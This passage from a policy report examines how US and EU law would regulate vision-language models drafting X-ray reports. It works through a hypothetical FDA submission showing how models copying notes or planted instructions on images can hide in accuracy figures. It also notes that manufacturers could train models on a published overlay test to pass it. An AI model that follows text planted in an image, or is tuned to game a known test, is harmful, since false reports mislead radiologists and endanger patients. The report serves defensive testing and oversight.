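US and EU law define a medical device largely by its intended purpose. Software sold to find pneumonia on X-rays is a device, but a general assistant usually isn't, even if it will describe an X-ray that a doctor uploads. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software intended to analyse medical images. A general assistant could therefore become a device if its developer promoted it for reading scans.

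This leaves the models in most of the experiments outside device regulation. Their developers don't have to show a regulator how well the models read scans, or tell doctors that a note on a slide can determine a model's answer. They also have no duty under device law to report a patient's injury, so cases of harm could easily go unrecorded. The American College of Radiology advises giving such tools extra oversight, but leaves that work to hospitals.

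The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities, not on whether someone uses it to read X-rays. A company that turns a chatbot into a diagnostic product can become responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system. From August 2028, the chatbot's developer would have to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing.

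But the European Union's amendment removes this duty if the developer has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That is reasonable for a developer that never wanted the chatbot in a hospital, but the company building the diagnostic product could then know little about how the underlying model responds to text. Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on information and technical access. This helps if the supplier has agreed to the use, but much less if the product was built against the supplier's terms.

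### A hypothetical report-drafting tool

Suppose a company asks the FDA in 2027 for permission to sell a VLM that drafts chest X-ray reports. The tool receives the image, the reason for the scan and any earlier reports. A radiologist edits and signs every draft.

The company submits results on 2,000 X-rays, each with one main finding that the tool should report. Forty of the images have a note that correctly states the finding. A tool that ignores notes and gets 90% of the images right would score 1,800 out of 2,000. A tool that is equally good on the other 1,960 images but always copies the notes would score:

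(1,960 × 0.90 + 40) ÷ 2,000 = 1,804 ÷ 2,000 = 90.2%

The copying tool looks slightly better. If all 40 notes were false, its score would still be 88.2%, which might not worry a reviewer who saw only the total. The reviewer would need separate results for the marked images and a test with false notes.

Existing rules give the reviewer grounds to ask for the following:

| Evidence | What it would show | Basis |
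|---|---|---|
| Every step from the stored file to the model's input | Whether side markers, notes and overlays reach the model | Device description (draft AI guidance) |
| The number of marked test images, with separate results | Whether true notes raised the score | Performance validation (draft AI guidance) |
| Drafts for the same images with and without false notes | Whether the tool copies what it reads | Performance validation, risk management (draft AI guidance) |
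| Drafts for images with planted instructions, and a plan for images altered before they reach the tool | Whether an attacker could change a report | Section 524B, cybersecurity guidance |
| A reader study in which some drafts repeat a false note | Whether radiologists correct the drafts | Risk management (draft AI guidance) |
| Instructions that warn about text and screenshots | Whether users know about the weakness | Labelling (draft AI guidance) |
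| The same marking tests after each update, with limits set in advance | Whether an update makes the tool more vulnerable | Change control plan |

The reader study is probably the hardest of these to replace. The company will argue that a copied note is only a draft error because a radiologist checks every draft. That is fair if radiologists catch the error, but experiments with wrong AI suggestions give good reason to doubt that they always will.

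Reports also contain many findings, and the test has to count each one separately. A false note about a collapsed lung might change only that finding in the draft, so an average over 100 findings would hardly change. For rare findings, there may be too few images to rule out a high flip rate, even if none of the answers change.

The earlier reports need a similar check, because false text can mislead a model even when it isn't in the image. The company could give the tool another patient's report and see whether that report's findings appear in the draft.

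An FDA reviewer still might not ask for such a test. The draft guidance binds neither the FDA nor the company, and US law requires the FDA to request the least burdensome evidence that answers its questions. The company could reasonably object to testing hundreds of kinds of marking, but it would have a much weaker case against testing the notes and labels that appear on its customers' X-rays.

In the EU, a notified body could ask for most of the same evidence today under the Medical Device Regulation. If Article 15 of the AI Act still applies to devices in August 2028, it would give the notified body a more specific basis for asking about false notes and planted text.

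### Whether regulators should prescribe overlay tests

An overlay test is a paired test with a set list of text or markings. The main argument for requiring one is that false labels reduced some chatbots' accuracy to zero, yet ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show the problem, as in the example above. Manufacturers also have little reason to volunteer a test that their products might fail. The extra cost should be modest, because manufacturers already have test images with known diagnoses and mostly need new versions of them. If regulators defined the measure, buyers could compare products.

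There are also strong arguments against prescribing the exact overlays. If a regulator published the wording, manufacturers could train their models on it, and a pass would show little about how the models handle other notes. One set of overlays wouldn't suit every product either. Pathology tools need testing with pen marks, and dermatology tools with ink and rulers, while a classifier that can't read doesn't need testing with a written diagnosis. A simple pass mark could even favour models that read badly, because they might miss the misleading text.

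These objections apply to a fixed set of overlays, but they don't justify submitting no evidence on markings. Regulators could require each manufacturer to list the markings common on its customers' images, report paired results for them, and justify any it leaves out. Reviewers could keep some test images private to make it harder to train a model for the test. Results would be harder to compare between products than with a single fixed test, but closer to what happens in hospitals.

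This may not require a new law. The FDA could add the request when it finalises its guidance on AI devices, and the European standards bodies could include it in the robustness and cybersecurity standards they are still writing.
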